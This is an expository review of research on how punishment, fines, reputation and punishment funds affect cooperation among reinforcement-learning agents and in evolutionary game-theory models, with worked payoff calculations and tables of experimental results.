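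By about episode 475, punishment had fallen lower than in any other set-up. With few defectors left, agents earned little by punishing, so the remaining defectors were under less pressure to change. Cooperation levelled off lower than it did with third-party punishment, and about 10 per cent of agents kept defecting even with partner choice. Without partner choice, cooperation fluctuated slightly after episode 750. Dasgupta and Musolesi interpret this as a cycle in which cooperation rises, punishment falls, some agents start to free-ride, and punishment rises again.

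Partner choice seems to have dampened the cycle. Agents in every set-up learned to pick cooperators almost every time. They did not generally prefer punishers, but under direct punishment they learned to favour agents that had punished defectors. These punishers then played more games and had more chances to collect bounties. So reputation helped when punishing already brought a net gain, but it could not make up for a net loss of 3 points.

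### More cooperation, less reward

Third-party punishers targeted defectors more reliably than direct punishers did in the early episodes, and their groups reached a higher level of cooperation. But cooperation spread so quickly that the agents had few encounters with defectors from which to learn whom to punish, and some went on punishing cooperators to the end. Punishing a cooperator removes 13 points from the group, compared with 1 point for punishing a defector, so even occasional mistakes reduce the group's reward considerably. The groups with direct punishment finished with substantially more reward, even though they cooperated less.

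Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated most and learned to cooperate fastest, but they earned the lowest total reward. They had twice as many opportunities to punish the wrong agent in every game.

Dasgupta and Musolesi see their results as further evidence that third-party punishment was the main force behind large-scale cooperation among humans. This comparison is limited evidence for such a broad claim, because the agents under third-party punishment could see reputations when they decided whether to cooperate, and the agents under direct punishment could not. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each set-up the inputs that had worked best for it in earlier tests. In those tests, third-party groups without this information ended up cooperating less, so part of the difference may come from what the agents could see rather than who punished them. Group size seems to matter little, since the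 general pattern was the same with up to 30 agents.

Random punishment also makes the results harder to interpret. The exploration rate of the punishment network starts at about 0.89 and never falls below 0.2, whereas the rate for the network that plays the game falls to 0.01. At the end of training, one punishment decision in five is still random, and half of these random decisions are to punish because there are only two options. An agent that has learned never to punish therefore still does so in at least 10 per cent of its decisions. When nearly everyone cooperates, nearly all of these random punishments hit cooperators.

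Random choices do not seem to fully explain why the punishment of cooperators persisted under third-party punishment, because the groups with direct punishment had the same floor on random choices. Suppose that 90 per cent of the agents in a group with direct punishment cooperate and that every agent has learned to punish only defectors. Random choices would cause 10 per cent of cooperators to be punished and 10 per cent of defectors to be spared. Nine in every hundred decisions would punish a cooperator and nine would punish a defector, so half of all punishments would be misdirected. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that practically none were, so their measure seems to exclude random choices. If so, the third-party punishers had failed to learn to spare cooperators.

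The floor also strengthens the negative result. Each agent made at least ten punishment decisions per episode, or 20,000 over a full run, and at least a tenth of these were random punishments. The agents with the 7-point bounty therefore punished at least about 2,000 times, and each time it left them worse off, so lack of practice does not explain their failure to learn to punish.

### When the punisher keeps the fine

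In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021) let the punisher keep whatever the target loses, so the bounty need not come from outside. At each step, every agent cooperates or defects and may name an action to penalize. The program then pairs agents at random. If an agent's partner took the named action, the fine passes from the partner to the agent; otherwise nothing happens. Fines therefore destroy no reward, and an agent loses nothing by trying to impose one.

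Pairs of Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma often ended in mutual defection without fines, but with fines they settled on full cooperation after about 500 steps. Schmid and colleagues then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game, in which each contribution of 1 point is doubled and shared by the whole group. More than 90 per cent of the agents cooperated when they could fine each other, while cooperation without fines was low and unstable. The fines were very large compared with the gain from defecting. In a group of 64, an agent gains slightly less than 1 point by keeping its contribution, and the fine is 160 in the run that Schmid and colleagues examine most closely.

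In that run, many agents at first defected and fined other defectors. Later, about 50 of the 64 cooperated and fined defectors, around 10 cooperated and fined cooperators, and about 4 defected and fined cooperators.

The minority that fined cooperators had found the more profitable strategy. With some 60 cooperators among 64 agents, an agent that fines cooperators collects the fine of 160 in about 94 per cent of its pairings, or about 150 points per step, while an agent that fines defectors collects about 10. If all the agents fully pursued their own interest, they would switch to fining cooperators, and cooperation would become the worst choice available. Schmid and colleagues note that even the two-player game has no stable equilibrium, and they suggest that learning may settle down only because the agents explore less and less. High cooperation in this experiment may therefore depend on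 training ending, or slowing down, before the agents learn that fining cooperators earns more.

### Shutting others out

A punisher can also profit without a bounty or a transfer if the punishment removes a competitor. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a forerunner of Harvest in which agents have a time-out beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the shooter loses a little time it could have spent eating, and the target misses the apples it would have eaten.

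Training passed through three phases:

- **Up to about episode 900.** The agents wandered around, ate what they came across, and gradually learned to head for dense patches of apples. They found no benefit in the beam and learned not to use it.
- **From about 900 to 1,500.** They had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had been moving at random.
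- **From about 1,500 onwards.** With apples scarce, agents discovered that removing a rival left more for themselves. They began to fire more often, and then did so even when apples were plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly more than its original level.

Self-interested agents can learn to use the beam because its benefit is immediate and private. The shooter gets the apples its target would have taken, within the same episode, even if the target learns nothing. It is doubtful that this counts as punishing defectors, because an agent gains by removing any competitor, including one that has harvested with restraint. The apples recovered because fewer agents were eating them at any moment. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents exhausted the apples much earlier.

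They also compared agents that used the beam with agents that did not, in groups with different mixes of the two. Late in training, an agent always earned more by using the beam, so self-interest led everyone to fire, but the average reward would have been highest if seven agents had not fired. A group can therefore end up with too much punishment when punishing benefits the punisher, whereas the second-order problem predicts too little.

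In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out, and harvested there without exhausting the apples, while the other eleven used up the apples everywhere else. The agent with the beam collected more apples than any of the others.

When all twelve agents had beams, inequality depended on the map's walls. On maps whose patches had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the patches were equally rich, but never did if one patch was richer than the rest. On maps with several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage. No agent's reward included other agents' payoffs, so none had a direct incentive to seek equality or inequality. The power to sanction others helped agents increase their own reward wherever the map made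 it easy to keep others out.

### Punishment imposed by rule

One way around a learner's reluctance to punish is to take the decision away from it. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a square grid, where each plays the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent learns only whether to cooperate or defect, based on how many agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, have cooperated. In each round, every cooperator has a 20 per cent chance of having to punish all the defectors next to it. It loses *c* for each defector it punishes, and each of those defectors loses *p*.

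Without punishment, about 47 per cent of the agents cooperated. When the cost of punishing was low, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the fine. When the cost was high, small fines reduced cooperation almost to zero. At a cost of 0.4 per fine, all agents defected when the fine was 0.62, but cooperation was high when it was 0.63.

The collapse happens because the rule ties punishing to cooperating. A cooperator surrounded by four defectors loses an average of 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.32 per round by imposing fines it did not choose to impose, on top of what the defectors take from it in the game. It can avoid this loss by defecting, so it learns to defect. Among four cooperators, a cooperator has nobody to punish, while a defector loses an average of 0.2 × 4 × 0.63 = 0.50 per round, which pushes it towards cooperation.

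Near the threshold, the outcome depends on whether a few clusters of cooperators survive the early decline. Zhao and colleagues tracked the agents' estimates and found that all the agents came to prefer defection at first, but later preferred cooperation wherever at least two of the five agents in the neighbourhood cooperated. Once compact clusters had formed, they grew until they covered the grid. With a fine of 1 and a cost of 0.525, some runs ended with cooperators covering the grid, while others with identical settings ended in almost complete defection.

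The outcome also depends on history. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it, cooperation did not return at the cost where it had broken down. In *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence on starting conditions in an evolutionary model, along with endless cycles. If a designer imposes punishment on a group of learners and sets the fine slightly too low, the punishment could therefore destroy cooperation that would have survived without it, and a small correction to the fine may not restore it.

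### Learning what an incentive does to others

The agents discussed so far treat the others as part of the environment. Yang and colleagues built agents that take account of how the others learn. Each agent has a policy and, separately, an incentive function, which decides how much reward to give each of the others in response to what they do. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and hand out rewards.
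2. Each recipient updates its policy, using both the game's rewards and those it received from others.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
4. Each giver works out how a small change in its incentives would have altered the recipients' updates, and how the altered policies would have affected its own reward in the second episode. It adjusts its incentives accordingly, after allowing for what they cost.

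The fourth step uses the chain rule. If ηᵢ stands for the parameters of agent *i*'s incentive function, θ̂ⱼ for those of agent *j*'s updated policy, and Jᵢ for agent *i*'s reward in the second episode, then

∇Jᵢ with respect to ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∇θ̂ⱼ with respect to ηᵢ)ᵀ · (∇Jᵢ with respect to θ̂ⱼ)

The first factor is how the incentive changes what the other agent learns, and the second is how that learning affects the agent that gave the incentive. Contributor A had no estimate of either, so it could not connect its fines with D's later change of policy.

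Yang and colleagues prove that two such agents converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, the agents consistently found the best solution to the Escape Room and arrived at a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup. In the simplest version, each agent knows exactly how the others update their policies. Yang and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent estimates how the others learn from their observations, actions and rewards. Their method covers rewards but not fines. The same calculation should in principle apply to fines, but in practice an agent that rewards good behaviour has to keep giving up some of its own reward to do so, whereas a punisher no longer has to once the defectors have reformed.

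### Punishing by formula

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, return to fines that leave the punisher poorer. They consider it unrealistic to assume that punishing brings a reward, as it does with Schmid's transfers. Their agents watch whether defection declines and punish less if it does not, rather than calculating how a fine affects another agent's learning.

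Each agent trains a network to predict which action by another agent would most reduce its own reward. It treats an action as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. The fine rises with that probability, so more harmful actions draw larger fines. The agent punishes every defection at first, then lowers its probability of punishing according to the share of past time windows in which the other agent's defection did not fall. If that share is a quarter, it punishes with a probability of three-quarters.

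In a public goods game with five players, where each contribution of 1 grows to 3 and is shared equally, a contributor gets back 0.6 and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a defector by δ, the defector loses 4δ, so contributing is the better choice when δ exceeds 0.1. The cost of punishing does not affect this threshold, because an agent bears it whether or not it contributes. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found full cooperation with fines of 0.3 or more, even when imposing a fine cost 1.4. With fines of 0.2, agents cooperated fully only if imposing a fine cost 0.4 or less.

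No agent free to learn when to punish would give up 1.4 to take 0.3 from another agent. Tang's agents do so because a formula decides when they punish, and they learn only how to play the game. The experiment therefore tests whether well-targeted punishment makes learners cooperate, not whether they would choose to punish.

The comparisons with other methods come closer to addressing that second question. Tang and colleagues gave several standard types of learner an ordinary punishing action and trained them on four grid games. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 point for any coin, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin is the partner's colour. In the Snowdrift game, one agent gives up some reward to clear snow for everybody. In the Stag Hunt, at least two agents must work together to get the larger prize. In Foraging, some agents can pick forbidden berries that permanently reduce the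 value of everyone else's.

Plain independent learners did not learn to punish effectively in any of the four games. A version with a separate punishment network also failed, although Tang and colleagues trained it to maximize the group's total reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found in *Avalon-M1* that a shared reward does not guarantee cooperation among language-model agents either, since cooperation in their tests varied with incentives and enforcement. Some more sophisticated learners did better in particular games. The best of them let agents mix their rewards with one another's. It nearly matched Tang's method in the Snowdrift game but did worse than plain independent learners in Foraging.

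Agents can neglect the game when they are rewarded for punishing. Under the method of Schmid and colleagues, agents pursued income from fines instead, and in three of the four games they earned less than plain independent learners. Under another such method, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. These failures support the concern about Schmid's public goods game, where agents profited most from punishing cooperation.

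Tang and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. The table shows the group's total reward from each game, leaving out fines and their costs.

| Game | Full method | Untrained defection network | Punishment probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

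Nearly all of the benefit depends on recognizing defection. Fines for the wrong actions are useless, which fits the early episodes of Dasgupta and Musolesi's direct punishers. Adapting the probability of punishing makes almost no difference when all the agents use the method, because they soon stop defecting and leave little to punish. It does matter against an opponent that never learns. Against an agent programmed always to defect, Tang's agent punished often at first and then less and less, while the version with a fixed probability kept giving up reward to impose fines that changed nothing.

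## When can punishers hold out against cooperators who leave punishing to others?

Most of the self-interested learners gave up punishing before it could change anyone's behaviour. Evolutionary game theorists also study whether punishers stay common once they have become common. In the simplest models, members of a population don't plan ahead or learn from past rewards. Each keeps the same strategy until it copies another member, usually one who earns more, or occasionally switches to a strategy at random, which theorists call a mutation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a mutant with another strategy earns less and dies out.

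### Three types in groups of five

Suppose random groups of five from a large population play a public goods game with the same returns as Tang's. Each contribution of 1 point grows to 3, and the contributor loses 0.4 on balance. Each punisher then fines every defector in its group 1 point and pays 0.3 points per fine. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) used these numbers.

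Let *w* be the share of punishers in the population, *x* the share of cooperators who do not punish, and *y* the share of defectors. Each member has four partners, and every partner who contributes is worth 0.6 to it. The average payoffs are

- defector: 2.4(w + x) − 4w
- cooperator who does not punish: 2.4(w + x) − 0.4
- punisher: 2.4(w + x) − 0.4 − 1.2y

| Punishers | Non-punishing cooperators | Defectors | Payoff of a punisher | Payoff of a non-punishing cooperator | Payoff of a defector |
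|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost none | 1% | 1.96 | 1.98 | −1.58 |
| 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 94% | 1% | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1% | almost none | 99% | −1.56 | −0.38 | −0.02 |

The payoffs fit Sigmund's account, in which punishers, when common, keep defectors out but slowly give way to cooperators who do not punish. When there are no defectors and the two types earn the same, members copy both equally often, and their numbers drift at random. The strategy of a single non-punisher among 99 punishers then has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over by luck alone.

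Defection becomes profitable again once punishers fall below 10 per cent of the population. As defectors spread, punishers must pay to fine more of them, and decline fastest. If only punishers and defectors remain, punishers must make up about 31 per cent of the population to earn more than defectors and recover. Dasgupta and Musolesi may have seen a milder version of this cycle in their trained agents.

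### Punishing those who do not punish

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that a norm could last if people also punished those who failed to punish offenders. In the first row of the table, a non-punisher saves an average of 0.012 points per game. About 4 per cent of groups contain a defector. If each of the three punishers in such a group also fined the non-punisher 1 point, the non-punisher would lose an average of about 0.12 points per game, ten times what it saves.

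This raises the question of who will punish the non-punishers. Sigmund objected that the same problem returns at each higher order of punishment. But the amounts at stake shrink quickly. A member who fines defectors but not non-punishers saves something only when its group contains both a defector and a non-punisher. If each type makes up 1 per cent of the population, the member saves less than a thousandth of a point per game. Hauert and colleagues note that punishment can also be stable if people tend to copy whatever is common, and even a weak tendency to do so could outweigh such a small saving.

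A greater difficulty is that when everybody contributes, nobody can tell who would have punished a defector, so non-punishers can still become more common by chance. Punishing them works only if occasional defections, perhaps by mistake, keep revealing who they are. Hauert and colleagues found that fining non-punishers made hardly any difference in their own model, because punishers, non-punishers and defectors were rarely present at the same time.

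The same mechanism can also stabilize norms that have nothing to do with cooperation, as Boyd and Richerson noted in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If people punish anyone who breaks a rule or fails to punish those who break it, following the rule is the best choice, whatever the rule is. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting as examples. The mechanism alone therefore doesn't explain why so many groups punish free riders in particular.

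### Selection between groups

Competition between groups could explain this, since groups that punish free riding do better than groups that enforce a pointless taboo. Biologists have long doubted that such competition can sustain cooperation in large groups, because free riders outcompete cooperators within every group. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argued in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that selection within groups is much weaker against punishment than against cooperation.

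In the example, contributing lowers a member's payoff by 0.4 points per game, however many others contribute. Punishing lowers it by 1.2*y*, which is 0.012 when 1 per cent of the population defects. Selection within a group therefore works more than 30 times as strongly against contributing as against punishing. If more cooperative groups occasionally displace less cooperative ones, this can offset the small loss from punishing, although it could not have offset the loss from contributing. Punishment then keeps defectors out of the group.

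Competition between groups can sustain punishment only if the groups stay different from one another. If people move or copy across groups too often, every group ends up with the same mixture of types, leaving no differences for competition to select between. Groups can compete without violence. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* also mentions people copying more successful groups or moving to them.

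### The option to stay out

Selection between groups helps sustain punishment, but a lone punisher in a population of defectors still does badly. Hauert and colleagues found a way for punishers to get started in a population that isn't divided into groups. They added a fourth type, the outsider, which stays out of the game and earns 1 point whatever the others do. This is more than the 0 each player gets if everyone defects, but less than the 2 each gets if everyone contributes.

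The option to stay out sets off a cycle even without punishment. When most players defect, outsiders earn more, so their number grows. Once most are outsiders, only two or three of a random group of five may be willing to play. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 becomes 3 and the contributor gets back 1.5, more than they put in, so cooperators spread. As the groups of players grow, the contributor's share of that 3 falls below 1, and defectors return.

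Punishers can enter this cycle when most members are outsiders. There are no defectors to fine then, so punishers do as well as other cooperators and are about as likely to replace the outsiders. If the other cooperators take over, defectors soon follow and the cycle starts again. If punishers take over, defectors cannot get in until non-punishers have replaced the punishers by drift, which usually takes a long time. Each turn of the cycle gives punishers another chance. The table shows the share of time that a population of 100 spent in each state when mutations were very rare.

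| Version of the game | Punishers | Non-punishing cooperators | Defectors | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play, punishment possible | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Players may stay out, no punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Players may stay out, punishment possible | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| As above, but punishers also fine outsiders | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

Fining outsiders backfires because it makes it harder for punishers to replace them. According to Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, the anthropologists Boyd and Sarah Mathew called this the first cogent explanation of how punishment could get started. The explanation does not apply where nobody can stay out, and Hauert and colleagues give preserving the climate as an example.

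Hauert's outsiders also have no effect on the players, which is often unrealistic. Patients who pay for private care make public hospitals less crowded, while an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group makes the group worse off. In *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) let each outsider add to or subtract from what the players share. When outsiders earned 1 point and had no effect on the players, punishers dominated if contributions were multiplied by at least 2. They needed a multiplier of about 1.4 if each outsider added a point, but one above 3 if each subtracted a point.

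Harmful outsiders make it hard for cooperation to restart. In a group where two contributors put in 1 point each, contributions triple, and three outsiders stay out, the contributors normally share 6 points and earn 2 each after subtracting what they put in. If every outsider takes away a point, the contributors share only 3 and earn 0.5 each, less than the outsiders' 1. In the version with harmful outsiders, the population spent 85 per cent of its time with everyone staying out.

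Helpful outsiders can also lead to constant defection, as happened when staying out earned only 0.5 points and each outsider added a point. Two defectors in a group with three outsiders then got 1.5 points each, so outsiders no longer displaced defectors and the cycle stopped. Song and colleagues also found that punishment almost never took hold if staying out brought a loss.

### A fund paid in advance

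When everyone contributes, nobody can recognize a non-punisher. A punishment fund addresses this problem. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares individual punishers with members who pay into such a fund before each game, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. Anyone who has not paid is easy to identify, even in a group without defectors, and the fund can fine that person too.

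In their model, a population of 100 in which both kinds of punisher competed was about 95 per cent individual punishers in the long run if nobody fined non-punishers. If punishers also fined those who did not punish, the fund's supporters took over completely and stayed in control. But with a payment of 0.7 per game to the fund, supporters earn only 1.3 points each when everyone contributes, while individual punishers earn 2 because they have nobody to fine. The fund lasts only if a member would earn less than 1.3 points by staying out.

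Punishers in Sigmund and colleagues' model still needed the game to be optional, since defectors won whenever everyone had to play. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, found that in very large populations punishment funds rarely emerge even when the game is optional, because of second-order free riders. A separate fund rewarding cooperators could move the population from free riding to a punishment fund, after which the rewards disappeared.

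People seem to prefer punishment funds to individual punishment when the funds also fine those who don't pay into them. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants given the choice picked such a fund, although it cost them money even when nobody defected.

### Neighbours and subgroups

In all these models except Boyd's, anyone can meet anyone. If players interact only with their neighbours, punishers can escape second-order free riders by living apart from them. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, placed players on a square grid where each plays with its four nearest neighbours and sometimes copies one of them. Cooperators form clusters, so they mostly benefit one another. When contributions are multiplied by 3.8,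 these clusters survive among defectors even without punishment.

Punishers and non-punishers form separate clusters, and each type competes separately with the defectors around it. A non-punisher surrounded by defectors gets no benefit from punishers elsewhere on the grid, so whichever type resists defectors better spreads. When a punisher surrounded by defectors lost 0.4 by punishing them, punishers displaced non-punishers once a defector surrounded by punishers lost more than 0.23, so the fine could be smaller than the punisher's loss. Defectors disappeared once the fine exceeded 0.36.

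Some societies restrict who may punish whom. In *Punishment in bipartite societies*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) divided a population into two subgroups, such as managers and employees. Everyone played together, but cooperators fined only the defectors in the other subgroup. Cooperation was stable if both subgroups imposed equal and large enough fines, but it could collapse if one fined much less than the other.

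Their equations show why when applied to the example above, with subgroups of equal size. Suppose employees take only 0.1 points from each manager who defects. Even when everyone else contributes, a manager who defects expects 0.2 in fines but saves 0.4, so managers start to defect. Once they all do, nobody is left to fine employees. Employees who contribute also lose points by fining the managers, so they stop contributing too, however heavily the managers had fined them before. Feng and colleagues assume that every cooperator punishes, so their result shows how the power to punish should be distributed but does not solve the problem of second-order free riders.

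### When anyone can punish anyone

Most of these models allow only cooperators to punish and only defectors to be punished. The human experiments had already shown that this is unrealistic. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed this restriction from the game with outsiders. Each player contributes, defects or stays out, and decides separately for each group whether to punish contributors, defectors and outsiders, which makes 24 strategies.

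In calculations for 100,000 random combinations of costs, fines and benefits, cooperation averaged 34 per cent without punishment and 87 per cent when only cooperators could punish and they punished only defectors. With all 24 strategies, the average was again 34 per cent, and fewer than 2 per cent of the combinations produced cooperation more than half the time.

Punishment worked in Hauert's model because it stopped the cycle while cooperators were dominant. But it can stop the cycle just as well when another type is dominant. Outsiders who punish contributors prevent cooperators from replacing them, and defectors who punish outsiders prevent outsiders from replacing them. Across the 100,000 combinations, about 40 per cent of players punished contributors, 41 per cent punished defectors and 37 per cent punished outsiders. Everyone would have been better off without punishment, but a population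 that gave it up would have been open to invasion by a type that still punished.

The objection depends heavily on outsiders who avoid the game and then give up some of their own payoff to harm its contributors. Rand and Nowak found some evidence for such people in an online experiment, where participants who chose to stay out of one game punished high contributors more in a later game that they had to play. Later experiments with a more varied set of participants did not confirm this, and found that free riders did most of the antisocial punishing. García and Traulsen showed in 2012 that if outsiders can neither punish nor be punished, cooperation can win again when mutations are rare, even though defectors can still punish contributors.

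That answer fails when mutations are common, meaning that people often try strategies at random. Hauser, Nowak and Rand studied this case in *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*. Random experimentation keeps producing people who punish defectors, which helps cooperation if only defectors can be punished. But if all kinds of punishment are possible, it produces just as many people who punish contributors, and the two effects cancel out. When mutations were common enough, punishment did not help cooperation, whether or not players could stay out of the game, and exempting those who stayed out from punishment didn't change this.

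Antisocial punishment also weakens the case for group selection and spatial structure. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, found that punishment promoted cooperation much less in a population of competing groups when defectors could punish too. Rand, Armao and colleagues (2010), in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion for players on a grid.

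Szolnoki and Perc, however, found an exception on the grid. They lowered the multiplier from 3.8 to 3, at which cooperators cannot survive without help, and allowed some defectors to punish cooperators. If every player punished, cooperation always died out. But when they included defectors who do not punish, cooperators who punish could take over the whole grid. Defectors who punish lose some of their payoff by fining the cooperators they border, so ordinary defectors, who are second-order free riders on this antisocial punishment, do better there and displace the defectors who punish. A thin layer of ordinary defectors then surrounds each cluster of punishing cooperators and shields it from antisocial punishment, while the cluster slowly advances into the layer.

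This works only if punishing is fairly costly relative to the fine, because otherwise antisocial punishers have little reason to stop. It also needs a very large population. In one run with 640,000 players, cooperators had almost died out before one small cluster began to grow, and in a smaller population they could easily have disappeared by chance.

### Visible funds and reputations

A more general answer is to let players see who is likely to punish before they decide whether to contribute. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) let players support either, both or neither of two funds, one that fines defectors and one that fines contributors. Players could also make their contributions depend on which funds existed. Together with the option to stay out, these choices gave 65 strategies.

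When players could not see the funds, the antisocial fund reduced cooperation by about 6 per cent. When they could see them, a stable mixture of two types emerged. A minority paid for the fund against defectors, while the majority paid for no fund and contributed only if that one existed. García and Traulsen call the majority opportunists. These players are second-order free riders, but they do not drive out the punishers.

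With five players, contributions that triple and a payment of 0.7 to the fund, a supporter always earns 1.3, because its fund induces everyone in its group to contribute. An opportunist earns 2 if its group includes a supporter and 0 otherwise. When supporters are rare, opportunists often end up in groups where nobody contributes, so supporters earn more on average. The two types earn the same on average when the share of opportunists is (0.7/2)^(1/4), or about 77 per cent. About 73 per cent of groups then have a fund.

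A member who set up an antisocial fund in a group that already had a fund against defectors would do worse. It could collect at most 3 points from the others' contributions, but would pay 0.7 for its own fund and lose 1.5 in fines, leaving at most 0.8. This mixture doesn't depend on an option to stay out either, so it also applies to dilemmas where nobody can opt out.

Reputation can do something similar for individual punishers. Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) found that reputation and punishment together restored cooperation in the optional game, even when every kind of punishment was allowed. But players have to find out what others have done, and *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) shows that this can be a serious obstacle. In its game, a passer-by may take an owner's property, and the owner may fight back, which harms both. Passers-by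 can first give up some of their payoff to check the owner's reputation. If every owner fights, checking gains them nothing, so they stop checking and leave property alone. Owners then never need to fight, and their willingness to do so can disappear through drift, just as punishment does in a population without defectors.

Deterrence could still last in this game if a check revealed only the owner's most recent response, but it broke down if a check revealed exactly how often the owner fought. Owners then fought just often enough to deter passers-by, and they became so alike that checking was no longer worthwhile. Once nobody checked, owners gained nothing from a reputation for fighting, and eventually they all gave up their property without resistance.

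### From imitation to learning from reward

Some of these results should also hold for agents that learn from their own rewards. Berger and De Silva note that the standard equations of evolutionary game theory can describe reinforcement learning as well as inheritance and some forms of imitation. Unused threats are a problem for learners too, because an agent that never meets a defector gets the same reward whether or not its policy would punish one. Training therefore does nothing to preserve that part of the policy.

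Selection between groups has no equivalent among independent learners, because an agent does not adopt the policies of a more successful group unless a designer copies them. The calculations based on rare mutations are also a poor guide, because they assume that copying makes a population almost uniform before the next new strategy appears. Learners do not copy each other, and agents trained together can settle on different strategies, as they did in Schmid's public goods game.

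Learners also keep exploring, so defection never disappears entirely. If agents in the example acted at random 10 per cent of the time, half of those choices would be defections, and a punisher would lose about 0.06 points per game. In a small population that learns by imitation, chance may hide a difference this small, but a learner that plays many thousands of games can detect it. But exploration also exposes non-punishers, so punishing them has a better chance of working than in a population where everyone always contributes.

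Hauser's results for frequent mutations come closer to these conditions, but a mutant in that model adopts a whole new strategy, which may be to punish every contributor it meets. An exploring learner takes one random action and then returns to its policy. Its random fines fall on contributors and defectors alike, so they lower rewards without giving anyone a reason to defect. Learners may therefore suffer less from antisocial punishment than Hauser's populations, unless the game makes punishing contributors profitable.

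García and Traulsen's visible fund seems better suited to learners than individual punishment is, because its supporters benefit within the same game. If the others are opportunists, a lone supporter earns 1.3 points, compared with 0 if no fund exists. The others must first learn to contribute when they see a fund, but they could learn this through exploration. Random payments would sometimes create a fund, and with a fine of 1.5 and a contribution of 1, contributing would immediately be the better choice. This requires the agents' observations to include the fund.

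## How do learning agents come to share a norm about whom to punish?

A fund for fining defectors has its target set in advance. Agents that punish individually have no preset target, and if they fine cooperators as often as defectors, the fines give nobody a reason to cooperate. To agree on a target, the agents need a norm, which is a shared pattern of punishing certain behaviour, together with the compliance this produces.

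### Enforcing a ready-made rule

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studied whether a group of learning agents would learn to enforce and obey a rule they were given. A fuller version appeared in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collect berries on a grid for 1,000 steps. The berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each, but one colour is poisonous. Eating a poisonous berry has no effect for 100 steps, after which each berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, and it trains on stretches of experience 100 steps long, so the poisonous berry and its first effect never fall in the same stretch.

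A rule built into the environment can make it easier for agents to learn whom to punish. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the environment marks the agent by changing its colour in the other agents' view, but not in its own. Every agent can punish others by hitting them with a beam, and whether a hit earns a net reward depends on whether the target is marked.

| Agent hit by the beam | Punisher | Target | Both together |
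|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

A successful punishment also removes the mark. An agent that cannot yet tell marked from unmarked neighbours gains from punishing them only if more than 57 per cent of its targets happen to be marked. For the offender, the penalty cancels the reward from almost nine berries and can come soon after the offence. An agent loses little by avoiding the forbidden colour, since there are 23 other colours.

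Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game: one with no rule, one with a rule against the poisonous berry, and one with that rule plus a pointless rule against a harmless berry.

In all three conditions, the agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked neighbours. They learned this fastest without a rule, because using the beam then never brings a net gain. With a rule, hits on marked agents then rose as the agents became better at catching offenders, and fell as they ate fewer forbidden berries. Enforcement had to come before compliance, because an agent has no reason to obey a rule that nobody enforces.

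Agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poison. Once the early learning was over, groups with a rule earned more than groups without one, even after subtracting the losses from punishment.

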